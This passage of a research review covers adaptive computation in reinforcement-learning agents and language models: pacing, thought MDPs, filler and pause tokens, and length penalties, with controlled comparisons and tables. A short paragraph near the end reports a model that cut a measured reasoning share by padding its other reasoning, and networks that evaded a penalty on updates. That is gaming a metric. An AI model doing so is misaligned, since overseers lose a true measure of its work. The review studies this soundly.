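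Another experiment switched adaptive stopping and the extra value estimates on and off separately. On PickCube, the reward was 0.421 with neither, 0.434 with only the estimates, 0.472 with only adaptive stopping and 0.488 with both. On RareEvent, the estimates accounted for nearly all of the gain. The effect of adaptive stopping on PickCube is hard to interpret, because the agents without it always made one pass and those with it made about three and a half. A separately trained agent with four fixed passes reached 0.491, so most of the gain may come from the additional passes, regardless of when the agent makes them.

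An agent's training data also influences how long it computes. An adaptive agent trained to imitate the play of a one-pass agent made exactly one pass on every decision, while one trained to imitate AIC on the same task averaged 3.34 passes. A learned computing time may therefore reflect the examples an agent copied, and not only what it gained by computing longer.

### A control for reading effort as evidence

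If AIC computes longest where computation matters most, then cutting its longest computations short should reduce reward more than cutting others short. Salla and Stepputtis found the decisions on which the trained agents used the most passes, roughly the top quarter. They forced the agents to make those decisions after one pass and measured the lost reward. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen decisions.

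The second comparison is more important because it accounts for how much computation is removed. Making the agent act after one pass removes seven passes from a decision that normally takes eight, but only one from a decision that takes two. The first experiment therefore removes much more computation from the long decisions than from the random ones, which on PickCube averaged 4.8 and 2.5 passes respectively. In the second comparison, the researchers cut random decisions short until they had removed the same total number of passes as they had from the long ones. The table gives averages over the nine tasks where AIC had beaten the fixed agent tuned for the same maximum depth.

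| Decisions cut to one pass | Loss of reward | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the most passes | 0.089 | |
| The same number, at random | 0.043 | 0.046 |
| Random, with the same number of passes removed | 0.078 | 0.012 |

About three quarters of the apparent effect came from how much computation the researchers removed, and the rest from where they removed it. The remaining difference was between 0.007 and 0.022 on seven tasks and close to zero on four others. This difference is good evidence that AIC places some of its computation well, but much weaker evidence than the first comparison suggests.

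The matched control could be slightly too strict. It has to cut short about twice as many decisions, and in each one it removes the second pass, which may help more than the seventh. A cleaner test would keep total computation the same and swap the recorded depths between states. Salla and Stepputtis propose this test but did not run it.

The same problem affects experiments on pacing. A network computes for longer in a six-step loop than in a two-step one, so if erasing its results does more damage after long loops, the reason might only be that more was erased. To show that a stall comes at a useful moment, researchers would have to erase the results of equally many steps elsewhere in the level and compare the damage.

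One of their measurements on PickCube avoids this confound by adding the same amount of computation everywhere. They divided 25,000 decisions into phases of the task and measured how the return changed when they gave the agent two more passes or limited it to one pass in total.

| Phase | Share of decisions | Average passes | Two more passes | Only one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the cube | 56% | 1.8 | +0.005 | −0.004 |
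| Making contact and grasping | 15% | 5.7 | +0.046 | −0.061 |
| Lifting | 15% | 4.9 | +0.038 | −0.047 |
| Stabilising and recovering | 15% | 6.2 | +0.053 | −0.069 |

Two more passes gained about nine times as much during grasping as during the approach, so the agent does compute for longer where computation helps more. Two extra passes add only 0.0025 to the depth penalty, so if that penalty is on a scale comparable to the gains in this column, the agent stopped too soon in every phase, most of all in those where it already computed longest.

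The ranking is also noisy for single decisions. The researchers counted contact, grasping, lift-off and recovery from a slip as critical moments, along with the steps next to them. These made up 23% of decisions on PickCube. The agent computed for unusually long on 74% of the critical decisions, but only 49% of its unusually long computations fell on them. That is roughly double the 23% expected by chance.

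A network can also learn sensible computing times without being trained on reward to decide when to stop. For comparison, Salla and Stepputtis trained a version whose stopping output learned only to predict whether one more pass would leave the action probabilities nearly unchanged, and to stop if so. On AntMaze, its reward was within 0.0001 of AIC's, and it averaged 3.65 passes to AIC's 3.15. A long computation in this agent means that its choice of action was still changing. The agent could have been correcting a bad choice or wavering between two equally good ones, and computing time alone would not show which.

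## Agents that can choose to think instead of move

Some agents have thinking as one of their actions. At each step, they either act in the world or compute further, and they learn from reward which to choose. Researchers studying pacing have to find cycles in a record of play and then argue about their purpose, but every pause by these agents is recorded as a choice. This makes it easier to see when training on reward leads an agent to pause for computation. The identity action of classical planning is similar, except that programmers write the rule for using it.

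### When reward alone produces thinking

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, asked when an agent would learn to think if nobody rewarded it for thinking. They started from the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward and a discount factor. Their *thought MDP* adds

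- a set of *thought states*, which describe the agent rather than the world,
- a set of *thought actions*,
- a rule for how each thought action changes the thought state.

At each step, the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. A thought action changes the agent's thought state but leaves the world as it was. It brings no reward and uses up a step, so later rewards are multiplied once more by the discount factor γ. The agent's behaviour depends on its thought state as well as on the world, so in effect it has a separate policy for each thought state and switches between them by thinking.

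Hanna and Corrado prove that the best policy in a thought MDP never thinks. If it took k thoughts before acting, its value would be γᵏ times its value in the thought state where it finally acted, so it could do better by taking that action at once. The proof assumes that some positive reward is always reachable and that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent could keep thinking to delay a penalty.

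Thinking can still appear on the way to the best policy. Hanna and Corrado analyse *policy iteration*, a procedure that calculates the value of the current policy in every state, switches each state to its most valuable action, and repeats. If the agent currently acts in thought state τ, and a thought would take it to τ′, the procedure selects the thought only if

γ v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ),

where v is the expected return under the current policy and s is the state of the world. So the agent must already play better from τ′ than from τ, by enough to make up for a step of discounting.

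In one example, an agent with two thought states stands on a line of ten squares with a goal at the right end. Its initial policy is to walk left in one thought state and right in the other. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the "left" state switches to the other state and then walks right. After four rounds, it walks right without switching if it is close to the goal, and after ten rounds it does so from every square.

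The agent needs a better sub-policy to switch to, and Hanna and Corrado suggest that pre-training on several tasks can provide one. They tested this on a 5 by 5 grid. They first trained a network to imitate an agent that walked back and forth between two corners, A and B. That agent occasionally output a corner's letter before heading there. The letters had no effect on the grid. The researchers then trained the network by reward alone to visit corner A and then corner B.

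The network that could output letters learned the task much faster than an identical network that could not. It output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second. Letters made up about 30% of its actions at first and settled at about 15%, roughly the share that two letters make up on a 14-step route. Networks that started from random weights failed to learn the task, whether or not they could output letters.

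The pre-trained network without letters eventually learned the task, because some of its moves worked like letters. After moving down two or three times in a row, it tended to continue to corner A. So an agent that could not choose to think used ordinary moves to change its own internal state, as a pacing agent might. Unlike pacing, these moves also brought it closer to the corner.

Hanna and Corrado also tested whether thoughts raise the expected return in eleven language models, counting any text outside the answer as thought. The models had to add five four-digit numbers. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 7.2% when they had to answer at once, and from 28.5% to 96.1% when the prompt also contained the partial sums. The researchers wrote the correct partial sums themselves, which left the models a single addition, so the experiment shows that a good thought state improved the answers but not that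 the models would have reached it by themselves. *MCPDisCo* (2026) uses the same formalism for a language agent that finds tools, runs them and returns an answer.

### Whether the pacing network fits the model

In Sokoban, the hidden state can serve as the thought state, and a loop that touches no box can serve as a series of thoughts. With Sokoban's discount factor of 0.97, six thoughts are worthwhile only if they raise the expected return by a factor of at least 1/0.97⁶, or about 1.20, which is close to the earlier break-even threshold. Thinking can therefore be worthwhile on some medium levels but not on the average one.

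The formal assumptions fit less well:

- Every step in Sokoban brings a penalty, while the thought MDP excludes negative rewards. This matters little at the start of a solvable level, where the agent has no larger loss to postpone.
- A thought action leaves the world unchanged, but each step of a loop moves the player, and only the complete loop restores the board. The networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained with a no-op come closer.
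- An agent in a thought MDP either thinks or acts, whereas the Sokoban network also computes while it walks towards a box.

The Sokoban network also started from random weights, so it had no existing abilities for a thought to activate. But the inequality applies to the current policy at any point in training. The network could first learn, in ordinary play, to improve its plan from step to step. Stalling would then begin to help on some levels. The gain from thinking steps was already large after 3.5% of training. If this account is right, early cycles should become common only after that gain appears, which researchers could check by counting cycles in the saved versions of the network.

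The proof that the best policy never thinks assumes that the agent can immediately take whatever action it would have chosen after thinking, as if it could look up the answer in a table. A network with a fixed amount of computation per step may be unable to calculate that answer in time, as in the problems that Ghugare and colleagues constructed. Pausing can then remain worthwhile however long the network trains, which may explain why a network still paces after 2 billion training steps.

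Hanna and Corrado distinguish their agents, which select thinking as an action in a thought MDP, from the Sokoban networks of Guez and Bush, where thinking is computation inside the policy. Pacing has elements of both, since the network plans internally but selects actions that give it more time to plan.

### Choosing how many simulations to run

Researchers had already built agents that learned when to stop thinking. In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) trained one to steer a spaceship among one to five planets, whose gravity bends its path. The ship can fire its thrusters only once and has to reach its mothership 11 time steps later. The agent's *controller* proposes a thrust, and its *manager* decides whether to carry it out or first simulate it with one of several *experts*, models that predict where the ship would go. A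 memory passes the results to the next proposal.

The total loss is the ship's final error plus a penalty τ for each simulation. The manager learns to minimise this total, while the controller learns to reduce only the error.

Hamrick and colleagues first trained agents that always ran a fixed number of simulations. With five planets, the lowest errors were as follows.

| Expert | Lowest average error |
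|---|---|
| None, so the agent fires at once | 0.583 |
| Simple feed-forward network | 0.375 |
| Interaction network, which models how bodies affect one another | 0.117 |
| Exact simulation | 0.068 |

With the two better experts, running more than two or three simulations made little difference to the error when there were one or two planets, but with four or five planets the error kept falling until the agent ran at least five to eight simulations.

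An agent with a manager can choose a different number of simulations each time. It ran fewer as τ rose, and more for harder scenes at the same τ. The researchers measured a scene's difficulty by the error of the agent that fires immediately, so the measure did not depend on the manager's choices. Compared with the best fixed number of simulations, the manager lowered the total loss by a median of 11% with the interaction network and 15% with the exact simulation. It did better even when simulations added almost nothing to the loss, perhaps because it stopped once it had found a good thrust.

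The manager did less well when it could choose between two experts. It used the more reliable one most of the time, unless that one carried a much higher penalty, but only 9% of the versions Hamrick and colleagues trained had a lower loss than the best fixed agent. They partly attribute this to an entropy bonus like the one in the Sokoban training. The bonus makes the agent simulate some of the time even when the penalty for simulating is so high that it should always fire at once, so an explicit choice to think can be a side effect of training.

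*Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to several actions in a row. At each step, its imagination-based planner either acts or imagines the result of an action, starting from the real situation or one it has already imagined. As the penalty for imagining rose, this planner also imagined less and flew worse, until it stopped imagining altogether. At low penalties, the entropy bonus had the opposite effect in this agent, which used fewer than the six imagined steps it was allowed. In some experiments, the penalty rose after every real action, which made it best to plan early, as discounting does in Sokoban.

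### Learning how to think but not when

In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) trained an agent that must think for 19 imagined steps before each real step. It takes the imagined steps in a learned *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions. At each one, the agent chooses a move and whether to go back to the real position and start another plan. It also receives summaries of its plans so far, such as the average and best return after each first move.

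Imagined steps bring no reward and no penalty. To prevent them from adding delay, Chung and colleagues used a discount factor of γ^(1/20) for each of the 20 steps, which multiplies to the usual γ. The agent therefore loses no reward by thinking, but it can't choose how long to think. Hanna and Corrado point out that it learns how to think but not when.

Chung and colleagues trained it on the same 900,000 unfiltered Sokoban levels as the pacing network. After 50 million steps in the game, it solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the world model. The original DRC had solved 93% at that point. Agents that imagined no steps did worse than the algorithm without the world model, those that imagined one did better, and nine were enough for the best performance. The agents also learned to abandon an imagined plan when it reached a position they couldn't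 undo, which suggests that an agent should consider irreversible moves when deciding whether to stop following a plan.

Because the schedule is fixed, the amount of thinking also can't indicate which positions the agent finds hard. Chung and colleagues list the fixed schedule as a limitation, and a later system, Dynamic Thinker, lets the agent decide when to imagine.

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, taught an agent to choose its thinking time in games where time passes while it thinks. They left a trained search-based planner unchanged and added a small network that chooses how long each search lasts. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, a search can take one to four frames, with 32 simulated lines of play per frame, while a fast policy that does not search moves the agent. In speed versions of Hex and Go, the board stays still during a search but the player's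 clock runs down.

In all five games, the agent that chose its search times did better than agents with any single fixed search time. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the planner ran the same average number of simulations per frame whatever the agent chose, so the improvement must have come from when it planned and not from more computation.

### A maze agent compared with people

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) compared an agent's choices to think with the pauses of people doing the same maze task. The maze was a 4 by 4 grid with a hidden goal, and a player who left one side came back in on the opposite side. After finding the goal, the player was moved to a random square and had to return to the goal as often as possible before 20 seconds were up. The walls and the goal then changed.

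The agent is a recurrent network with 100 units. At each step, it either moves, which takes 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds, or performs a *rollout*, which takes 120 milliseconds. In a rollout, the agent imagines up to eight moves drawn from its own policy and stops early if it imagines reaching the goal. The network then receives the list of imagined moves and whether they reached the goal. Training does not penalize rollouts, but each one uses time the agent could have spent moving.

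After training, the agent used rollouts on about 30% of its steps. It used more of them when it was far from the goal and at the start of a return trip, when it had a new route to plan. Jensen and colleagues ran several experiments to find out whether these pauses helped:

- They forced the agent to perform a set number of rollouts after it first found the goal, and then prevented any more. The agent needed fewer moves to return as the number of rollouts increased, up to at least 15.
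- When they withheld the results of the rollouts from the network, the improvement was much smaller. Most of the benefit therefore came from the imagined routes and not from extra passes through the network.
- When they prevented rollouts altogether, the agent collected fewer rewards.
- When they kept the number of rollouts in an episode the same but moved them to random times, it also collected fewer rewards.

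The second experiment differs from Sokoban, where thinking steps help even though they supply only extra passes. The last experiment is close to the test that Salla and Stepputtis proposed. It shows that the agent timed its rollouts usefully, because the agent with randomly timed rollouts did the same amount of thinking.

The agent became more likely to take the first imagined move after a rollout that reached the goal, and less likely to take it after one that failed. It could therefore improve its behaviour without any change to its weights.

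The same researchers had 94 people play the game online for a small bonus per completed trip. In some episodes the game showed the best route, and the researchers treated response times in these episodes as the time needed to see the maze and press a key. They estimated this delay and subtracted it from response times in ordinary episodes to estimate how long players thought before each move. Like the agent, people thought for longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of a trip.

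The researchers then put the agent through each player's exact sequence of positions and measured how likely it was to choose a rollout at each one. The table shows how well different measures predicted human thinking times, as correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no correlation.

| Predictor of a person's thinking time | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 0.272 |
| Agent's probability of a rollout | 0.186 |
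| Agent's probability of a rollout, after removing the effect of distance | 0.070 |
| Agent's probability of a rollout while still searching for the goal | 0.098 |

The comparison with people is useful because the agent wasn't trained to imitate them. It learned when to pause from the trade-off between planning and moving, and people facing the same trade-off paused in similar situations. The correlation remains after controlling for distance, which is evidence that the similarity isn't only due to both slowing down on long routes.

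The agent's rollout probability accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation in people's individual thinking times, and about 0.5% once the researchers remove the effect of distance. Some of the unexplained variation must be noise, since single response times are erratic. But distance alone predicted people's pauses better than the agent did, so most of the agreement could arise from any system that takes longer to work out longer routes.

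The comparison also can't show that people use rollouts. Jensen and colleagues built rollouts into the agent and chose how long each would take, and they use "thinking" for any internal process that guides a decision. People also played well after reading the instructions, whereas the agent trained for 8 million episodes.

Smaller networks often used more rollouts than larger ones that played equally well, and networks of every size used fewer as training went on. The decline over training fits the prediction from thought MDPs that agents think less as their policy improves. The difference between sizes suggests that limited capacity is one reason agents keep thinking. If the same applied to Sokoban, a smaller DRC should pace more than a larger one at the same level of play.

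### Comparison with replay in rats

Jensen and colleagues also compared rollouts with *replay*, in which neurons that track an animal's position fire in rapid sequence while it rests, as if it were travelling along a path. They reanalysed other researchers' recordings from three rats in a maze with movable walls. The rats alternated between a home location, fixed throughout a session, and a random one.

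Before trips home, the replayed paths crossed walls less often and passed through the home location more often than chance would predict. If a path reached home without crossing a wall, the rat's next move matched the path's first step 62% of the time, compared with 40% for other paths. Before trips to a random location, which the rats didn't know in advance, there was no reliable difference. When a rat replayed several paths in a row, the later ones were more likely to lead home, and so were the agent's later rollouts.

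Some of this resemblance is by design, because the researchers made rollouts routes that the agent imagines while standing still. The relationship between replay and behaviour is more informative, but they could not tell whether a replay changed a rat's next move or reflected a move it already intended to make. The rats also had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for their next reward, so they gave up little by thinking. The time they spent at a reward location did not depend on the distance to the next goal. The recordings are therefore evidence about what the rats may have been planning, but not about how an animal weighs thinking against moving.

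Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people's replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning was more useful (*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*).

### Agents that save computation

An agent can also learn when not to think. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, using Atari games and DQN, a standard method in which a network estimates the value of every action. An ordinary DQN agent runs its network every five frames, or 12 times a second. Their version, Compute DQN, chooses both an action and how long to repeat it, from 5 to 40 frames, and does not run the network again until that time is up. Each decision subtracts a fixed amount from its reward. The researchers set this amount for each game based on the average reward an ordinary DQN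 agent earned per decision.

Over 46 games, Compute DQN averaged 3.6 decisions per second, 3.4 times fewer than DQN, and scored higher on 75% of the games. The largest gain was 487%, in Amidar, and the largest loss was 30%, in Demon Attack.

The saving is easier to interpret than the higher scores. Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, so Compute DQN, which decided less often, experienced considerably more gameplay. The researchers found that the games with the largest savings were not necessarily those with the largest gains, which makes this extra experience a less likely explanation for the higher scores. Repeating actions may also have raised scores, since it can help an agent explore and link rewards to earlier actions.

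Orenstein and colleagues then varied the penalty for each decision from a tenth to ten times its usual value. The agents made fewer decisions as the penalty rose. In Pong, they still played well at very low decision rates, but in Breakout and Asterix they scored lower when the penalty was high.

In Pong, the agent decided more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often after hitting it. The frequent decisions gave it fresh information and finer control over its paddle. Although they resemble well-timed thinking, they couldn't build up a plan, because a DQN network carries no hidden state from one decision to the next. In Breakout, the decision rate halved during the first million decisions, before the agent could play well, and rose again as it improved. At first, the agent had little to gain from choosing carefully, so it did best by making as few choices as possible. An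 agent can thus use little computation on a hard task because it has not yet learned to benefit from more.

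## Running the same tests on language models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another run through the network. Extra text before an answer therefore gives the model more computation, much as extra steps before a push do for the Sokoban network. Researchers can add text without content to see whether answers improve, compare the length of a model's reasoning with the difficulty of the question, and penalize length during training.

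Extra steps lengthen the chain of calculation in the Sokoban network, where six steps form a single chain of 54 layers. Most language models are *transformers*, which carry no hidden state forward and work from the whole text so far. At every layer, a transformer computes a vector for each token through *attention*, which mixes in the vectors of earlier tokens from the layer below. If a model with 60 layers reads 100 dots after a question, it runs 6,000 more layer computations. But each layer can use only what lower layers have produced, so no chain of calculation is longer than 60 layers. The dots let the model do more calculations in parallel and store partial results that later tokens can read.

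Written reasoning also adds depth. The word the model chooses at its top layer enters the bottom layer on the next run, so a partial result it has written down can pass through all 60 layers again. Pacing steps, like the dots, have no content, but they lengthen the chain of calculation as written reasoning does.

### Filler and pause tokens in small models

Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 answered common test questions no better after meaningless *filler tokens* than when they answered at once. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether transformers can't use filler or these models just hadn't learned to. They trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether a list of short digit sequences contains three that add up to a multiple of ten in every position. With 12 sequences, it scored 66%, close to guessing, when it had to answer at once, and 100% when filler dots came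 before the answer. With six sequences, it didn't need the dots.

The puzzle suits filler because each dot can add up one pair of items, and the next layer can then check whether a third item completes the sum. The network learned this only when half of its training examples spelled out the sums of pairs. When trained on dots alone, it stayed at about 71% accuracy on a longer version of the puzzle. When trained on examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones, it failed to learn the method in eight of nine runs.

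Pfau and colleagues also explain that with any reasonable (polynomial) number of filler dots, a transformer can still solve only highly parallel problems. With enough written reasoning, it can also solve others, such as working out whether a path connects two points in a network. Finding a route for a Sokoban box is a problem of this sort, so dots would be a poor substitute for pacing.

Within that limit, extra tokens let transformers with a fixed number of layers compute more functions, as London and Kanade (2025) prove in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. Their two-layer networks learned parity, the task on which Graves had tested ACT, only with the extra tokens. But *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, if each attention unit reads only one earlier token at a time, solving parity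 with dots takes a number of them that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the list, while written reasoning needs only about one step per item.

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to use a *pause token* and ignored its output until the last pause. With pauses in both the original training and the later training on each task, the model improved on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 percentage points on questions about a passage, but only one point on school mathematics problems, from 7.5% to 8.5%. Using pauses only in the later training gave smaller gains on about five tasks and lowered performance on some others.

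Such gains need not come from extra time. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on one set of number sequences and then on another. With pauses in the second round, the network learned the new set equally well and forgot much less of the old one. In their reinforcement learning experiments, they used pauses only when updating the model, and it still improved even though it wrote its answers without them. Goyal and colleagues' results provide a partial check, because a model that originally trained with pauses but later did without them gained clearly on only two tasks. The Sokoban test avoids the problem because it uses the same trained weights with and without the pause.

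### Filler and repeated questions in models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models can benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without counting ("1 2 3…") after the problem. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, a count to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. On generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, its accuracy was 46.8% without filler, 58.7% with a count to 100 and 55.5% with a count to 1,000, so the gain peaked and then shrank, as it did in Sokoban.

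Greenblatt also repeated the problem instead of counting. The table gives the share of arithmetic problems solved.

| Model | Problem once | With counting to 100 | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |

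Repeating a question is not a pure test of thinking time, because it also changes what information the model has as it processes the prompt. Each token in a transformer can draw only on the tokens before it, so when a list comes before the question about it, the model processes the list without access to the question. If the whole prompt is repeated, the model processes the second copy of the list with the question available. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) found that repeating the whole prompt significantly improved 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, though the seven models dated from early 2025 or before, and newer ones might have gained from the padding too.

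The effect of filler depends heavily on the task. DeepSeek V3 gained almost nothing from it in Greenblatt's arithmetic tests, but its score nearly doubled on another task in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026).

| Task, answered without written reasoning | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall two facts and add them | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
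| Solve a short chain of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Kimi K2.5, a newer model trained to reason in writing, also scored higher on the equations when the researchers suppressed that reasoning (46%, up from 31%).

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication. Counting to 100 as filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on multiplication, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either task. GPT-5.5 already multiplied correctly 98.5% of the time, leaving room for a gain of at most 1.5 points. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is the least secure because the researchers couldn't place the filler in that model's replies themselves, and they warn of selection effects.

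### Whether the model works on the question during the filler

When Brauer and colleagues put the filler before the question, where its tokens can't attend to the question, the gain disappeared. This resembles the proposed Sokoban control of running the network on an empty room first, and the result suggests that the gain comes from computation on the particular question.

They also read intermediate results from the model's vectors. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first fact appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both facts usually appeared but the sum did not. On the equations, the steps appeared across the filler in the same layer order as when the model answered immediately, as if it had spread the same computation over more positions. This fits the view that filler adds width but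 not depth, although the comparison is visual and covers one task.

To test whether the answer depends on these stored results, the researchers replaced the vectors at the filler positions with those from another equation problem. This changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, and in 6.4% the model gave the other problem's answer. The evidence on this point is more direct for filler than for stalls, because Taufeeque and colleagues did not run their erasure test on stalls.

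But Baherwani and colleagues found that filler can help even when the model cannot use it to work on the question. When they prevented Qwen3-235B's filler tokens from reading anything before them, the filler still improved the model's multiplication in prompts without worked examples. It may have shifted the model's attention or the positions of later tokens. Filler can also change the kind of reply a model gives. Lists of animals or colours reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score to almost zero because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. Researchers who find an effect of filler therefore still have to move it, mask it or replace its contents before treating the result as a measure of thinking time.

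### Letting the model choose when to pause

In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained language models to decide when to pause. After each token of text, the model can predict the next one or output "don't know", which gives it another pause, up to three in a row. Training rewards the probability of a correct prediction, regardless of when the model makes it.

The self-paced model was compared with one that always waited for the third pause. Both models process the same number of pauses and differ only in when they commit to an answer. On school mathematics problems, a model without pauses scored 47.6%, the one with fixed pauses 53.2% and the self-paced one 53.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from having pauses rather than from self-pacing. In predicting ordinary text, though, self-pacing accounted for about two fifths of the improvement.

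The model paused in sensible places. It rarely paused after words such as "according", where the next word is easy to guess, and paused longer after plural nouns. It didn't slow down within strings of digits, just as Graves's networks didn't spend extra computation on identification numbers. When the researchers discounted the reward by 1% for each extra pause, the model paused less and predicted text only slightly worse. Many of the pauses had therefore done little to improve its predictions.

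### Reasoning length and difficulty

Current models mostly get their extra time from written reasoning, which developers let users adjust. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifts its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and makes its output about 2.5 times as long. Returns diminish at the highest settings, and *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that higher settings often produce more reasoning for small gains in accuracy.

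These settings show that extra reasoning helps, but not whether models spend it on the right questions. One check is to compare a model's reasoning length with the time people need. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B reasoned more on questions that took people longer, after controlling for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found the same tendency in o4-mini for invented words, but no general match across models. As with the maze agent and its human players, the agreement may show only that some questions take more steps.

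Models also misjudge how much effort a problem needs. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that write tens or hundreds of times more than an ordinary model on trivial problems for a marginal gain. On hard problems, models tend to abandon promising approaches too early. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that wrong answers on hard tests used 225% more tokens than right ones and included far more switches between approaches, so a long answer can be a sign of repeated false starts.

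He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sorted mathematics questions by how often three small Qwen3 models solved them. Answer length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model almost always or almost never solved. On questions it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of its correct answers and was lower for shorter or longer ones. This is roughly what the value of computation predicts.

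The evidence is weaker than it looks. If a model nearly always or never solves a question, its accuracy on that question can't vary much with length. The researchers also didn't set the lengths, so some answers may have been long because they had already gone wrong. Cutting the reasoning off at set points and asking for an answer each time would show whether the errors came before the extra length.

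### Penalizing or rewarding length in training

He and colleagues then changed the reward for length, the nearest counterpart to changing the no-op penalty in Sokoban. They trained some models with the reward

r = y − L/L_max,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the reasoning and L_max is the longest length allowed. Others received a bonus of the same size instead of the penalty. Under the penalty, reasoning that runs longer by a tenth of the limit must raise the chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points to be worthwhile.

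Under the penalty, Qwen3-4B at first wrote less and stayed about as accurate, but later in training its average output length rose again, mainly because its wrong answers grew longer. The researchers suspect that the pressure to be brief damaged its ability to finish valid solutions. The bonus lengthened the reasoning, but later in training the extra text was increasingly cyclical. These cycles resemble pacing in form, but the bonus itself is enough to explain them.

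The training algorithm may have made the penalty cruder than the formula suggests. It samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each by its distance from the group's average reward, divided by the spread within the group. If every answer in the group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division makes those differences count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers in other groups. The model then learns to give short answers to the questions it can't solve.

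The method that He and colleagues propose avoids this. For each question, it splits the sampled answers into a shorter and a longer half, rewards length if the longer half is more accurate, penalizes it if the shorter half is, and ignores it if the two halves are equally accurate. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote 37% less than it had before the training, and the method beat ordinary training by up to four points on a mathematics contest.

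Models can also reduce a measure of length without reducing the computation it is meant to measure. In one variant of an experiment, Baherwani and colleagues penalized a model for the share of its reasoning that it spent on the second of two questions. The model lowered that share by padding its reasoning about the first question, much as Graves's networks had evaded a penalty on their expected number of updates.

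None of these penalties exactly matches the no-op experiment, because they apply to all reasoning at once. A closer test would penalize written reasoning but not pause tokens, and check whether the model moves its thinking to the pauses. There is some reason to doubt that it would. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning with filler in its examples and no penalty on the filler. The model came to prefer certain fillers and improved at the task, but gained no lasting advantage from having filler.

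### Other reasons for long or redundant text

Several causes besides a need for time can make a model write more than it must:

- **Imitation.** People restate questions, hesitate and check their work in writing, and a model trained on their text can copy these habits whether or not they improve its answers.
- **A reward for length.** Training that favours longer text, as in the bonus experiment, produces padding.
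- **Habit.** *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces long answers to easy questions to training that teaches models to think at length without teaching them to judge difficulty.
- **Questions with no answer.** The survey describes models that notice early that a question lacks a necessary fact and then go round in loops of self-doubt, much as the Sokoban network circles on locked levels.

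One kind of redundant text does seem useful. Leviathan and colleagues observe that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason often begin by repeating parts of the question. Repeating the prompt for models helps much less when they reason step by step, with 5 significant gains, 1 loss and 22 ties. Imposing thinking steps on an agent that already paces has a similar effect. They suggest training a reasoning model on repeated prompts, because it might then learn to stop repeating them. If it did, imitation would be an unlikely explanation for the habit.

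### Cheap calls by agents before they commit

A language-model coding agent lists folders, reads files and runs tests before it edits anything. Some of these early tool calls look like stalls, such as reading the same file twice when nothing has changed. The experiments above didn't involve such an agent, so they don't show whether its early calls give it useful computing time.

The results may differ from those in Sokoban because an agent that writes out its reasoning can think for longer without calling a tool, and most of its early calls bring it new information. Even a redundant call returns text, and a second copy of a file may help the agent for the same reason that repeating a question can.

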